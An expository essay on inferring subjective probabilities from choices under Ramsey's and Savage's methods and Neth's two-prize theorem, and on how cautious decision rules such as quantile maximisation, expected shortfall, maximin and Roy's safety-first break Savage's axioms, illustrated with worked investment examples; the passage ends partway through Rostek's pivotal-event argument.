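# Inferring the beliefs of agents that guard against the worst outcomes

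## How choices reveal probabilities when an agent maximises expected utility

Subjective probability is an agent's degree of confidence that an event will happen, such as rain tomorrow. Nobody can observe this confidence directly, so decision theorists, who study choice under uncertainty, infer it from the agent's preferences. A person who would rather win $100 if it rains than win $100 if it stays dry presumably thinks rain is more likely. Frank Ramsey sketched a method for turning such preferences into numbers in his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability". Leonard Savage (1972) gave the best-known proof that an agent's preferences, taken together, can determine a single probability for every event, in *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954.

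Both methods work for an agent that maximises expected utility. Such an agent assigns each outcome a utility, which is a number for how much it wants that outcome. It scores each option by multiplying each outcome's utility by its probability and adding the results, then picks the option with the largest total. Many agents choose differently. A pension fund that has to survive a crash, or a householder who buys too much insurance, may judge an option mostly by how bad its bad outcomes are. How much of the inference from choice to belief still works for them depends on which steps assume that the agent maximises expected utility.

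### States, events and acts

Savage introduced his vocabulary with the example of a cook who has broken five good eggs into a bowl. A sixth egg, still whole, may be rotten, and the cook has three options.

| | The egg is good | The egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | six-egg omelet | no omelet, five good eggs lost |
| Break it into a saucer first | six-egg omelet, a saucer to wash | five-egg omelet, a saucer to wash |
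| Throw it away | five-egg omelet, a good egg wasted | five-egg omelet |

The columns are *states*. Each state describes one way the world might be, in all the detail that matters to the decision. A dozen eggs, each good or rotten, make 4,096 states. An *event* is a set of states, so "exactly one of the dozen is rotten" is an event with twelve states. The rows are *acts*. An act is defined by its row of outcomes, so two options with the same outcome in every state count as one act.

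To *prefer* one act to another means, roughly, to choose it when only those two are on offer. An agent is indifferent between two acts if adding a tiny bonus to either would be enough to make her choose it. A *constant act* yields the same outcome in every state. None of the cook's three acts is constant, but ordering a five-egg omelet from the café next door would be. The theory takes only preferences between acts as given, and uses constant acts to define preferences between outcomes. The cook prefers a six-egg omelet to a five-egg one if she would choose the larger when she could have either for certain.

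Now suppose the cook reaches for the saucer. She may think the egg is probably bad, or she may think it is almost certainly good but dread losing her breakfast. Her choice depends on a belief and a desire, both unknown to the observer, and every method for recovering beliefs from choices has to separate the two.

Savage thought it a mistake to ask the agent directly which event she finds more probable. He doubted that "more probable to me than" has one clear meaning for everyone, and he thought an answer unconnected to what the person does had no use in a theory of decision. He was content to ask people what they *would* do in a described situation, at least when the purpose was to check one's own decisions for consistency.

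### Ramsey's ratio of utilities

Ramsey's solution was to start from one belief that choices reveal even when the agent's utilities are unknown, and build the rest on it. Bradley (2004), in *Ramsey's Representation Theorem*, reconstructs the procedure in four steps.

It starts with a proposition P whose truth the agent does not care about in itself, such as whether a dust storm is blowing on Mars. Ramsey's term for such a proposition is "ethically neutral". Offer the agent two bets: sun tomorrow if P is true and snow if it is false, or snow if P is true and sun if it is false. Suppose the agent likes sun better than snow and is still indifferent between the bets. Writing p for the probability of P and u for utility, expected utility then requires

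p·u(sun) + (1 − p)·u(snow) = p·u(snow) + (1 − p)·u(sun),

which simplifies to (2p − 1)·(u(sun) − u(snow)) = 0. The two utilities differ, so p must be ½.

Once the observer has found a proposition P that the agent considers exactly as likely as not, they can compare differences in the agent's utility. If the agent likes "A if P, D otherwise" at least as much as "B if P, C otherwise", then u(A) − u(B) must be at least as large as u(C) − u(D), because the probability ½ multiplies every term and cancels. To build a utility scale from such comparisons, the observer assigns 1 to some good outcome and 0 to some bad one, then looks for an outcome that the agent finds exactly as good as an even chance between them, and assigns it ½. Halving again gives ¼ and ¾, and so on as finely as needed.

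The last step turns the scale on an event E of any kind. Find a best, a middling and a worst outcome, b, m and w, such that the agent is indifferent between m for certain and a bet that pays b if E happens and w if it does not. Expected utility makes u(m) equal to p(E)·u(b) + (1 − p(E))·u(w), and so

p(E) = (u(m) − u(w)) / (u(b) − u(w)).

If Ann is indifferent between a sure outcome with utility 0.3 and a bet that gives her an outcome with utility 1 if it rains and utility 0 if it stays dry, her probability of rain is 0.3.

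Every stage of this method assumes that the agent maximises expected utility. Ramsey knew that the theory does not fit all behaviour and called it "a useful approximation to the truth". Bradley defends him by arguing that all measurement presupposes some theory of the thing measured. That seems fair, but it also means that a wrong theory gives wrong measurements. Suppose Ann believes that rain has probability 0.3, but values any bet at the halfway point between its expected utility and its worst outcome. On a scale from 0 to 1, she values the bet on rain at 0.15 and the bet on dry weather at 0.35. Even an observer who already knew her utilities would get these two figures as her probabilities from Ramsey's formula. They sum to 0.5, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey*, the definition presupposes that the probabilities of a proposition and its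 negation sum to 1. An observer who checks only the bet on rain would therefore get a wrong probability with no sign of the error.

Ramsey's method also needs outcomes at every level of value, because otherwise there may be no guaranteed outcome that the agent values exactly as much as the bet. The method would fail for an agent that only sorts outcomes into "good" and "bad", even though such an agent could still think one event more likely than another.

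### Savage's axioms

Savage started with comparisons of events, which require only two prizes. Suppose a man takes a brown egg and a white egg out of the icebox. An experimenter offers him a dollar if the egg he picks proves good, and promises to replace both eggs with good ones whatever happens. If he picks the brown egg, he thinks it more probable that the brown egg is good than that the white one is. Without the promised replacement, his breakfast would depend on the same eggs as his dollar, and his choice might reflect what he wants to eat as well as what he believes. In general, an agent prefers to have the better prize on the event it thinks likelier, and the ranking of events revealed by these bets is the agent's *likelihood relation*.

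That ranking behaves like a probability only if preferences satisfy certain conditions. Savage gave six that matter here, P1 to P6, and a seventh that concerns only acts with infinitely many outcomes.

*Ordering* (P1) requires that the agent can compare any two acts and that its preferences never form a cycle. Bets are acts, so the ranking of events is also complete and has no cycles.

Under *the sure-thing principle* (P2), if two acts have the same outcome throughout some event, that shared outcome makes no difference to the choice between them. Savage's illustration is a businessman who would buy a property if he knew the Republican candidate would win, and also if he knew the Democrat would, so he buys without waiting for the election. The principle also keeps an agent's bets consistent with the way probabilities add. Suppose an agent prefers a bet on rain to a bet on snow, and both bets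 are changed to pay out on hail as well, where no two of the three can happen together. The extra prize is common to both bets, so the agent still prefers the one that includes rain.

The same principle defines preference *given* an event as the agent's preference between two acts once they are made to agree everywhere outside the event. An event is *null* if the agent is indifferent between any two acts that agree outside it. The outcomes in a null event never affect the agent's choices, so the agent treats the event as impossible. Any part of a null event is null, and so is the union of finitely many null events.

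The axiom of *stable tastes* (P3) requires that learning that some non-null event has happened does not change which of two outcomes the agent prefers. Some ordinary choices seem to violate it. For example, a man might buy a bathing suit for a picnic by the lake but a tennis racket for a picnic inland. Savage's answer is that the outcomes are things like a swim with friends, or sitting on a hot beach with a useless racket, rather than owning a bathing suit. P3 keeps utility from varying with the state, an assumption that later critics have strongly challenged. *Savage for dummies and experts* (Abdellaoui and Wakker, 2020) reports Hartmann's proof that P3 follows from the other axioms when they include the seventh, though not if every act has only finitely many outcomes.

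Under P4, the event a person prefers to bet on does not depend on the size of the prize. Someone who bets on the brown egg for a dollar should also bet on it for a penny. Otherwise, which event he seems to think likelier would depend on the prize. Savage concedes that a person might not bother to think for a penny and might change his mind for a dollar, but he sets this difficulty aside by pretending that thinking takes no effort.

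*Non-triviality* (P5) requires that the agent prefer some outcome to another. An agent indifferent between all outcomes has no reason to prefer one bet to another, and any probability would then fit its choices, as Mandolesi (2017) notes in an appendix on classical decision theory in *Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics*.

P1 to P5 make the likelihood relation a *qualitative probability*. It ranks every pair of events, puts no event below the impossible one, puts the certain event strictly above the impossible one, and keeps the order of two events when the same disjoint event is added to both. This ranking may not determine a single numerical probability. If Ann would rather bet on a dry day than on rain, and those are the only two states, her probability of rain may be any number below ½. The five axioms also do not guarantee that any probability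 measure agrees with the ranking, as *On rereading Savage* (2021) warns. In 1959, Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg found finite rankings that satisfy every condition for a qualitative probability but match no numerical one.

### Fine divisibility

P6 makes it possible to move from a ranking of events to numerical probabilities. For events, it requires that if B is less likely than C, the agent can divide all the states into finitely many cells such that B together with any single cell is still less likely than C. Savage argued for it using a coin. Suppose Ann gives rain probability 0.30 and a strike 0.31. Seven flips of a fair coin have 128 possible sequences, each with probability a little under 0.008, so she would still rather bet on the strike than on "rain or this sequence", for any particular sequence. The coin need not be fair, as long as enough flips make every sequence sufficiently improbable.

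The full axiom is stronger and covers acts as well as bets. If the agent prefers f to g, the states can be divided into finitely many cells so that the agent still prefers f after either act is changed to any outcome on any one cell. No outcome can then be infinitely bad, because such an outcome would overturn the preference however small the cell. Savage accepted this, writing that people talk as if immediate death had a utility of minus infinity, but that nobody who would cross a street to greet a friend acts that way.

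P6 can also fail in a subtler way, without any catastrophe. *On rereading Savage* connects this failure with the Allais paradox, a pattern of choice in which people give up a lot of expected value for certainty. If only a small event keeps an act from being a sure thing, removing that event can make preference jump out of proportion to the event's probability, even when all the outcomes are ordinary sums of money.

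P6 also requires infinitely many states. With finitely many, some event would be the least likely of those that are not null. P6 would require dividing all the states into cells less likely than that event, so every cell would have to be null, but finitely many null cells cannot make up the whole world. Abdellaoui and Wakker show that this requirement is stronger than necessary. They replace P6 with two weaker conditions. The first rules out an infinite sequence of disjoint, equally likely, non-null events. The second, solvability, says that if a better outcome on the whole of an event would reverse a preference, then the better outcome on some part of it would produce exact indifference. A world of n equally likely states satisfies both conditions when the agent distinguishes only two levels of outcome, and the probability is still unique. Some additional structure is still needed, though,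 because a ranking of a few events alone is compatible with many probabilities.

### The theorem and the count

The theorem for acts with finitely many outcomes is this. If preferences satisfy P1 to P6, there is a probability p on events and a utility u on outcomes such that the agent prefers f to g exactly when f has the higher expected utility. The probability is unique outright: only one assignment of numbers to events fits. An event is null exactly when its probability is zero. The utility is unique up to scale and origin, like temperature. Replace u by a·u + c, with a positive, and every preference comes out the same, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit agree on which day was hotter. (Ramsey's ratio is safe from this freedom, since a and c both cancel.)

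The proof is constructive, so it shows how to find the probability p(E) of an event E. It divides the states into n cells that the agent considers equally likely, then finds the largest number k such that the agent considers E at least as likely as k of those cells combined. The probability of E lies between k/n and (k + 1)/n, so k/n converges to p(E) as n grows.

In the example of Ann and the rain, suppose her choices will reveal a probability of 0.3. She regards some coin as fair. One flip gives two equally probable cells, and she would rather bet on heads than on rain, so she considers rain less probable than one cell. Two flips give four cells, each with probability 0.25. She would rather bet on rain than on any one sequence of flips, but she would rather bet on any two sequences than on rain. Each further flip doubles the number of cells.

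| Flips | Cells (n) | Cells that rain outweighs (k) | Lower bound k/n | Upper bound (k + 1)/n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 0.250 | 0.375 |
| 5 | 32 | 9 | 0.281 | 0.313 |
| 7 | 128 | 38 | 0.297 | 0.305 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 307 | 0.2998 | 0.3008 |

The last row takes ten bets rather than a thousand. The observer finds k by comparing rain with 512 cells, then with 256, then with 384, halving the range each time.

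The counts also show why the result is a probability and why it is unique. Suppose Ann gives snow a probability of 0.05, and rain and snow cannot both occur. Snow outweighs 51 of the 1,024 cells, and "rain or snow" outweighs 358, the sum of 307 for rain and 51 for snow. For any two events that cannot both occur, the count for their union can exceed the sum of their counts by at most one. One cell is a fraction 1/n of the total, which goes to zero as n grows, so the probabilities add. The probability is unique because any probability that respects Ann's ranking must give each of n equally likely cells exactly 1/n, and must therefore lie between the same two bounds in every row.

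Savage did not want to assume a fair coin, so his proof begins with cells that are only nearly equal in probability, meaning that no r of them together are likelier than any r + 1. These are enough to determine probabilities in the limit. He then derives exact equality from P6. To halve an event, he divides it into two parts and a remainder, chosen so that either part combined with the remainder is at least as likely as the other part. He keeps moving pieces of the remainder into the two parts until it is less likely than any non-null event, at which point the two parts are equally likely. Abdellaoui and Wakker use a method closer to laboratory practice. They choose one small event as a unit and divide the world into n pieces that are each as likely as the unit, plus a less likely leftover. If an event is at least as likely as k of these pieces but less likely than k + 1, its probability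 lies between k/(n + 1) and (k + 1)/n.

### Neth's theorem: bets with two prizes

The count uses no utilities and no acts more complicated than a bet with a good prize and a bad one. This suggests that most of Savage's axioms are stronger than we need to recover probabilities, and *Better Foundations for Subjective Probability* (Neth 2023) proves that they are.

His reason is that real people do not maximise expected utility. Some prefer a sure $1 million to a lottery with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing, but also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. The two decisions differ only in a shared 89% of cases, where both options pay $1 million in the first decision and nothing in the second. By the sure-thing principle, that difference should not affect the choice. People who show this Allais pattern violate the principle,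 so Savage's theorem does not apply to them, yet they clearly have beliefs about chances and use them to choose. Others choose options that are clearly worse. In an experiment by Birnbaum and Navarrete, most subjects chose an 85% chance of $96, a 5% chance of $90 and a 10% chance of $12 over a 90% chance of $96, a 5% chance of $14 and a 5% chance of $12, even though the option they rejected has at least as good a chance of paying at least any given amount.

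Neth therefore restricts the axioms to bets with two prizes, b and w, where the agent prefers b. The ranking of such bets with the same prizes must be complete and transitive, it must not depend on which prizes they are, and the agent must prefer some outcome to some other. Two further axioms replace the sure-thing principle:

- *Certain Prize*: getting b for certain is at least as good as any bet between b and w, and any such bet is at least as good as w for certain.
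- *Alternative Prize*: the agent prefers betting on X to betting on Y exactly when it still prefers the bet on X after both bets have been changed to pay b in some further event Z as well, where Z overlaps neither X nor Y.

An urn holds red, black and yellow marbles. If Ann would rather win a dollar if a red marble is drawn than if a black one is, Alternative Prize requires her to prefer a dollar on "red or yellow" to a dollar on "black or yellow". It doesn't restrict her preferences among lotteries with three prizes, so she can show the Allais pattern without violating it.

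These conditions are both necessary and sufficient for the likelihood relation to be a qualitative probability. If Event Richness, the events version of P6, also holds, then exactly one finitely additive probability matches the ranking, and it can be found by the same count of cells. Preferences over all other acts may be incomplete, circular or unreasonable. But the agent has to make very fine distinctions of likelihood, whereas Ramsey's agent had to make them of value.

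Neth acknowledges that the method excludes some agents. A gambler who enjoys the thrill may prefer a risky bet on b to b itself, which violates Certain Prize. People who avoid bets with unknown odds can violate Alternative Prize. Anyone who has no view on whether rain tomorrow is likelier than life on Mars violates the completeness condition. Because the axioms are necessary, relaxing them cannot accommodate such agents as long as the method infers likelihood from two-prize bets. Neth writes that "a fundamentally different approach" would be needed.

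Agents that guard against bad outcomes resemble the people Neth wanted to readmit, in that they violate expected utility when choosing among complicated options but may have perfectly good probabilities. However, their preferences can be coarser than their beliefs, and his theorem delivers exact agreement between the two: p(X) is at least p(Y) if and only if the agent finds the bet on X at least as good as the bet on Y. Any difference in probability, however slight, has to show up as a strict preference. In the last row of the table, Ann has to like a bet on rain at least as much as a bet on 307 cells and strictly less than a bet on 308, though the chances of winning the 307 and 308 bets differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point. An agent that looks only at the edge of the worst 5% of cases sees the same losing outcome in both of those bets, so it is indifferent between them. Savage's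 critics worried about the opposite problem, preferences that are finer than numbers. Koopman, for example, held that a mathematical point's striking a given line is more probable than an impossibility, though both have probability zero.

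## Different ways to guard against bad outcomes

Judging acts by the edge of the worst 5% of cases is one way to be cautious. An agent can also maximise expected utility with a utility function that drops steeply for losses. It can judge acts by the average of their worst cases, or by their single worst outcome. Or it can set a level of loss that it regards as catastrophic and minimise the chance of a greater loss. These five rules often lead agents with the same beliefs to choose different acts.

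Suppose Ann has three investments to choose from, with gains and losses in thousands of dollars. Act A pays 100 with probability 0.97 and loses 1,000 with probability 0.03. Act C pays 5 for certain. Act D pays 30 with probability 0.999 and loses 60 with probability 0.001. These probabilities are Ann's own beliefs, and we assume for now that the observer knows them.

| Score | A | D | C | Ranking |
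|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 67 | 29.91 | 5 | A, D, C |
| Expected utility, strongly risk-averse (as a sure sum) | −649 | 29.85 | 5 | D, C, A |
| 5% quantile | 100 | 30 | 5 | A, D, C |
| Expected shortfall at 5% | −560 | 28.2 | 5 | D, C, A |
| Worst outcome | −1,000 | −60 | 5 | C, D, A |
| Chance of an outcome below −50 (lower is better) | 3% | 0.1% | 0% | C, D, A |

### Steep utility

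An agent that maximises expected utility can be cautious only through the shape of its utility function. One convenient shape is u(x) = −e^(−x/k), where a smaller k means a stronger aversion to risk. An observer can see what a given k implies by finding the guaranteed sum of money that has the same utility as each act's expected utility.

With k = 1,000, act A is worth 41.6 to Ann and still comes first. With k = 100, the value used in the table, she would rather lose 649 for certain than take A. With k = 8, act D is worth −4.8 and falls below C. These three values of k produce all three rankings in the table, so an observer could not tell from Ann's ranking of A, C and D which rule she follows.

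More choices would help, because an expected utility maximiser always trades probability against severity. If the chance of losing 60 on D fell to one in a million, Ann would prefer D to C even with k = 8. Ayres and Sandilya (1986), in *Catastrophe avoidance and risk aversion*, point out that this limits how much utility such an agent can sacrifice to avert a catastrophe, and that the limit is proportional to the catastrophe's probability. For example, if the catastrophe has utility 0 and ordinary life has utility 1, a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe lowers expected utility to 0.999, so removing it is worth at most a thousandth of the agent's utility.

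### The edge of the tail

Rostek (2010), in *Quantile Maximization in Decision Theory*, defines the τ-th quantile of an act as the smallest number z such that the outcome is z or less with probability at least τ. For act A and τ = 0.05, −1,000 is too small, because the outcome is −1,000 or less with probability only 0.03. The next outcome up is 100, so A's 5% quantile is 100.

The quantile maximiser therefore ranks the acts just as expected value does, but for a different reason. If the loss on A were a billion dollars instead of a million, A's expected value would fall to −29,903, but its 5% quantile would still be 100. A quantile maximiser with τ = 0.05 accepts a 3% chance of catastrophe because it ignores how bad the outcomes in its worst 5% are. It would also refuse to insure. Full cover for A's bad outcome would have a fair price of 33 (3% of the 1,100 difference between the two outcomes),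 but Ann would turn it down even at a price of 1, since 99 for certain is less than A's 5% quantile of 100. Rostek similarly predicts that in a stylised market for drug insurance, only agents with τ = 0 insure fully, even at fair prices.

The ranking depends heavily on τ. For τ above 0.001 and up to 0.03, A is worth −1,000 and the ranking becomes D, C, A. A's value also drops sharply at the threshold. With τ = 0.05, a version of A with a 4.9% chance of disaster is worth 100, and one with a 5% chance is worth −1,000.

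Quantiles have the advantage of depending only on the order of outcomes, so an agent can use them for careers or school grades, where it may not make sense to say how much better one outcome is than another. Rostek cites a result by Chambers that quantile rules are essentially the only ones that use order alone and still respect stochastic dominance, the principle that one act is at least as good as another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of outcome. Quantiles are also insensitive to mistakes about extreme outcomes, which is useful for an analyst who distrusts the data on those outcomes but dangerous for an agent who mainly cares about them.

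### The average of the tail

Banks use the same quantile with its sign reversed, under the name Value at Risk. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, observe that this figure answers a strange question, namely what the *minimum* loss is in the worst 5% of cases. They propose asking for the expected loss in those cases instead. With the sign chosen so that larger is better, the expected shortfall of an act f is the average of all its quantiles from 0 up to α:

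ES_α(f) = (1/α) ∫₀^α Q_p(f) dp.

The worst 5% of cases for A consist of the 3% in which Ann loses 1,000 and another 2% in which she gains 100. The average is (0.03 × (−1,000) + 0.02 × 100) / 0.05 = −560. For D it is (0.001 × (−60) + 0.049 × 30) / 0.05 = 28.2.

A simpler definition, the average of all outcomes at or below the quantile, gives a badly wrong value here. A's 5% quantile is 100, and every outcome of A is 100 or less, so this "tail average" covers the whole distribution and comes to 67. An agent using it would choose A. The two definitions agree when outcomes vary continuously, but Acerbi and Tasche (2002) warn in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* that they can differ when the distribution has jumps. The distributions for all three of Ann's acts have jumps.

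Expected shortfall covers a range of attitudes to risk. *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (Singh, Lacotte and colleagues, 2017) notes that it equals the ordinary expected value at α = 1. As α shrinks to zero, it approaches the worst outcome. For any α of at least 0.03, act A scores 100 − 33/α. Ann would prefer A to D only if she averaged over more than 47% of cases. C scores higher than D only when α is below about 0.4%.

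### The worst outcome

A worst-case agent prefers the act whose lowest outcome with positive probability is highest. This rule, often called maximin, is the quantile rule with τ = 0. It ranks C first because Ann cannot lose with C, and it would rank C above D even if D's chance of losing 60 were one in a billion. Rostek reports the usual complaint that people who followed the rule "would not invest, would not drive". The rule differs from maximin over a set of priors, which compares worst *expected utilities* across several probability distributions.

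### The catastrophe line

"Safety First and the Holding of Assets" (A. D. Roy, *Econometrica* 20(3), 1952) proposes a rule in which the investor chooses a disaster level d and then minimises the probability of ending up below it. A quantile maximiser instead fixes a probability and compares outcomes.

With d = −50, the safety-first ranking is C, D, A, the same as the worst-case ranking. Rostek even lists Roy among those who formally analysed maximin. But the two rules separate as soon as the line moves:

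- At d = −100, C and D are equally safe, because neither can lose that much.
- At d = 10, C is certain to fall short, and the ranking becomes D, A, C.
- At d = 50, only A has any chance of clearing the line, so the safety-first investor takes the act most likely to ruin her.

The last case shows that the rule is cautious only if the line marks a real catastrophe rather than an ambition. Chiu, Wong and Li (2012), in *Roy’s Safety‐First Portfolio Principle in Financial Risk Management of Disastrous Events*, state Roy's principle with an additional condition, that expected final wealth be no lower than the disaster level. This excludes some desperate gambles. If d = 50, a 10% chance of 60 and a 90% chance of losing 1,000 beats C on the probability of clearing the line, but its expected value is −894, so the condition rules it out. (It rules out C as well.)

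An investor who knows only an act's mean m and standard deviation σ can still apply the rule approximately. Roy used Chebyshev's inequality, which implies that the probability of an outcome at or below d is at most σ²/(m − d)² whenever m is above d. With d = −50, this upper bound is 0.13% for D, close to the true 0.1%, but 257% for A, which is uninformative because no probability can exceed 100%.

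Arzac's (1974) *Utility Analysis of Chance-Constrained Portfolio Selection* studies a rule related to Roy's, under which the investor maximises expected wealth subject to a cap on the probability of ruin. With ruin at −50, Ann chooses A if the cap is 5%, D if it is 1%, and C if it is zero. Unlike the quantile maximiser, this investor responds to the size of the loss, because a larger loss lowers expected wealth.

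Arzac also considers an investor who cares only about expected wealth and the probability of ruin but satisfies the axioms of expected utility. Markowitz had shown that her utility must equal wealth above the line and wealth minus a fixed penalty below it. With the line at −50, a penalty under about 1,279 makes A the best of Ann's acts, one between 1,279 and 24,910 makes D best, and anything larger makes C best. Someone with this utility who starts below the line will gamble to get back above it. Markowitz thought this counted against the function, but Arzac finds such gambling plausible for people trying to reach a minimum standard of living, and cites research on Pakistani farmers and American oil prospectors.

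The capped rule can also select portfolios that would not be optimal under any penalty. In Arzac's example, three portfolios have ruin probabilities of 0.35, 0.55 and 0.75 and expected values of 0.89, 0.97 and 1.12. An investor who caps the ruin probability at 0.6 picks the middle one. A coin toss between the other two has the same ruin probability as the middle one, 0.55, and a higher expected value, about 1.0. An investor with Markowitz's utility function therefore always prefers one of those two to the middle one.

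### Which of Savage's axioms fail

If Ann's probabilities are finely divisible, as Savage required, all the rules give a complete ranking without cycles (P1) and rank some acts strictly above others (P5), provided that the investor with a capped ruin probability considers only acts within the cap. Some of the rules violate the sure-thing principle (P2), the requirement of stable tastes (P3) or the continuity axiom (P6).

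| Rule | Axioms it breaks |
|---|---|
| Expected utility, however risk-averse | none |
| Quantile, with τ between 0 and 1 | P2, P3, P6 |
| Expected shortfall, with α between 0 and 1 | P2, P3 |
| Worst outcome | P2, P3, P6 |
| Roy's rule, without the condition on expected wealth | none |
| Highest expected value with a cap on ruin | P2, P6 |

The quantile, expected-shortfall and worst-case agents all violate P2, even in a choice between two bets on one coin flip. Act f pays 10 on heads, act g pays 20 on heads, and both pay the same amount on tails. If that amount is 0, the worst 5% of cases are all tails, so each agent scores both acts at 0. If it is 30, the worst cases are heads, so each agent prefers g. Under P2, the amount paid on tails should not affect the preference, because it is the same for both acts.

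Each agent's preferences over the same coin flip also violate P3. The agent prefers 20 to 10, and heads is not a null event, but when tails pays 0, the agent is indifferent between getting 20 and getting 10 on heads. More alarmingly, the quantile maximiser is indifferent between act A and a sure 100, even though A replaces the 100 with a loss of 1,000 in 3% of cases.

Under expected shortfall, changing a payoff that two acts share can even reverse a strict preference between them. Suppose two disjoint events each have probability 0.01. Act f pays 10 on both, while act g pays 0 on one and 25 on the other. If both acts pay 25 in all remaining cases, their expected shortfalls at 5% are 19 for f and 20 for g, so the agent prefers g. If both pay 5 in the remaining cases, the expected shortfalls are 5 for f and 4 for g, so the agent prefers f.

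P6 fails for the quantile maximiser because a small change in a bet's probability of winning can make its quantile jump. With τ = 0.05, Ann strictly prefers a bet that wins 100 with probability 0.96 to one that wins 100 with probability 0.95, where either pays nothing if it loses. If the second bet also wins on any other non-null event, however improbable, its quantile jumps from 0 to 100 and her preference disappears. No division of the world into cells is therefore fine enough to preserve her preference. P6 also fails for the worst-case agent, because a loss of 1,000 on a single non-null cell makes C worse than D.

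An agent that maximises expected shortfall passes this test. Changing an act by L on a cell with probability ε changes its score by at most εL/α, which becomes negligible as the cells shrink.

P4, the axiom about the size of the prize, holds under all three tail rules. Rostek notes that an agent who maximises the median satisfies only three axioms of Machina and Schmeidler's generalisation of Savage's theorem, namely ordering, non-triviality and a version of P4.

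Roy's rule amounts to maximising expected utility with utility 1 at or above the line and 0 below it. Levy and Sarnat (1972) subtitled their article *Safety First* "An Expected Utility Principle", which describes the plain rule exactly. The rule drops the assumption that more money is always better, but that assumption is not one of Savage's axioms. His method for finding probabilities works without change on an agent that follows the rule, as long as one prize lies above the line and the other below.

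The cap on ruin is different because, as Arzac notes, it contradicts the continuity and independence axioms of utility theory. With a fixed cap, no gain in expected wealth, however large, can compensate for a slight excess in the probability of ruin. Savage's P6 plays the role of continuity, and his P2 that of independence. The cap breaks P6. Suppose an act has a ruin probability of exactly 5%, the most the cap allows, and a high enough expected value to be preferred to C. Ruin on one more non-null cell takes the act over the cap, so C is now preferred. The cap also breaks P2. Suppose A is changed to pay 5, as C does, in cases with a total probability of 3% where it used to pay 100. Ann still prefers A to C, since the altered A has an expected value of 64.15 and a ruin probability of 3%. If both acts instead lose 1,000 in those cases, the ruin probability of the altered A rises to 6%, over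 the cap, while that of C rises only to 3%, so her preference reverses.

### Diversification

In *Coherent Measures of Risk*, Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999) set out four properties that a measure of risk ought to have. A holding that never does worse than another should not count as riskier, doubling a holding should double its risk, and adding a sure sum should reduce the risk by that sum. The fourth property, subadditivity, requires that the risk of two holdings together be no greater than the sum of their separate risks. Value at Risk has the first three properties but not the fourth.

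Act A is an example of what can go wrong. Suppose Ann can put all her money into A, or split it equally between A and an independent investment with the same odds.

| | All in A | Half in each |
|---|---|---|
| Gain of 100 | 97% | 94.09% |
| Loss of 450 | – | 5.82% |
| Loss of 1,000 | 3% | 0.09% |
| Expected value | 67 | 67 |
| 5% quantile | 100 | −450 |
| Expected shortfall at 5% | −560 | −460 |

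Splitting the money makes the million-dollar loss over thirty times less likely, but it raises the probability of losing anything from 3% to 5.91%. That is above the 5% threshold, so the quantile maximiser puts everything into A. The agent that maximises expected shortfall splits the money.

Expected shortfall never penalises diversification in this way, and Acerbi and Tasche give a short proof. The worst 5% of cases for a combined holding may not be the worst 5% for either part, so each part does at least as well in them, on average, as in its own worst 5%. Acerbi and Tasche add that this matters in practice because a bank that sets aside capital for each branch according to that branch's risk wants to know that the total will cover the whole bank. In their view, a measure without subadditivity should not be called a measure of risk.

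Rostek replies that this criticism does not apply to quantile maximisers. Practitioners usually impose Value at Risk as a constraint on someone who is maximising an average, and Artzner and colleagues in effect showed that it captures too little of what that person cares about. Rostek argues that a quantile maximiser, who does not care about spread, does care about downside risk, meaning how likely an act is to fall short of some level. On her account, a lower τ means a greater aversion to this risk. This notion of risk still applies when outcomes have no numerical scale or the mean does not exist, whereas one based on spread may not.

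The reply shows that the quantile rule expresses a consistent attitude to risk, but not that the rule is a good safeguard against catastrophe. Rostek herself advises against using it where the spread of outcomes is a concern. Whether a quantile maximiser avoids concentrated risks also depends on her threshold. With τ = 0.02, Ann would diversify, because the quantile is −1,000 for the single investment and −450 for the split.

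## Quantile maximisers: a unique probability, found indirectly

A quantile maximiser violates three of Savage's axioms, and his method of inferring likelihood from bets almost completely fails for it. Its choices can still determine a unique probability for each event. Rostek proved this for every τ strictly between 0 and 1, provided that the agent's probabilities are finely divisible. Her proof uses new axioms and a less direct way of comparing events.

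### Savage's bets sort events into two classes

Suppose Ann ranks acts by their 5% quantile, and an observer offers her a bet that pays 100 if an event E happens and nothing otherwise. The bet's 5% quantile is 0 if her probability of getting nothing, 1 − p(E), is at least 5%, and 100 otherwise. She therefore values the bet at 100 if p(E) is above 0.95 and at 0 if it isn't. If she used the τ-quantile instead, the cut-off would be 1 − τ.

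An observer who uses Savage's method would conclude that Ann finds every event as likely as either the impossible event or the certain one. She values a bet on rain, to which she gives probability 0.3, no more than a bet on a meteorite hitting her house. She values a bet on an event with probability 0.96 as much as a sure 100.

Losses reveal slightly more about Ann's probabilities. Let a *loss on E* be an act that costs Ann 1,000 if E happens and pays her 100 if it does not. She minds the loss only if p(E) is at least 0.05, because its 5% quantile is then −1,000; when p(E) is lower, the quantile is 100. Using bets and losses together, the observer can sort events into three classes by probability: below 5%, between 5% and 95%, and above 95%. A rare catastrophe falls in the lowest class whether its probability is 4% or one in a billion.

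Ann also violates Neth's Alternative Prize axiom, and the way she violates it suggests how to infer her beliefs. Suppose she believes that an urn holds 30 red marbles, 2 black and 68 yellow. A bet on red and a bet on black are both worth nothing to her, so she is indifferent between them. Now let both bets pay on yellow as well. "Red or yellow" has probability 0.98 and is worth 100 to her, while "black or yellow" has probability 0.70 and is still worth nothing. She now strictly prefers the first bet, even though the same prize was added to both. Alternative Prize forbids this pattern, but her new preference shows that she thinks red is more likely than black, which her indifference between the original bets did not.

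### The pivotal event and the new axioms

Suppose an act loses 1,000 with probability 3%, loses 100 with probability 4% and gains 100 with probability 93%. The probabilities, added up from the worst outcome, reach 5% within the second event, so Ann values the act at −100. Rostek calls the event that supplies this value *pivotal*. Ann would not care if the loss of 1,000 became a loss of a million or shrank to 100, or if the gain of 100 became a gain of a million or turned into a loss of 100. She cares only about the outcome on the pivotal event and whether each other outcome is better or worse than that one.

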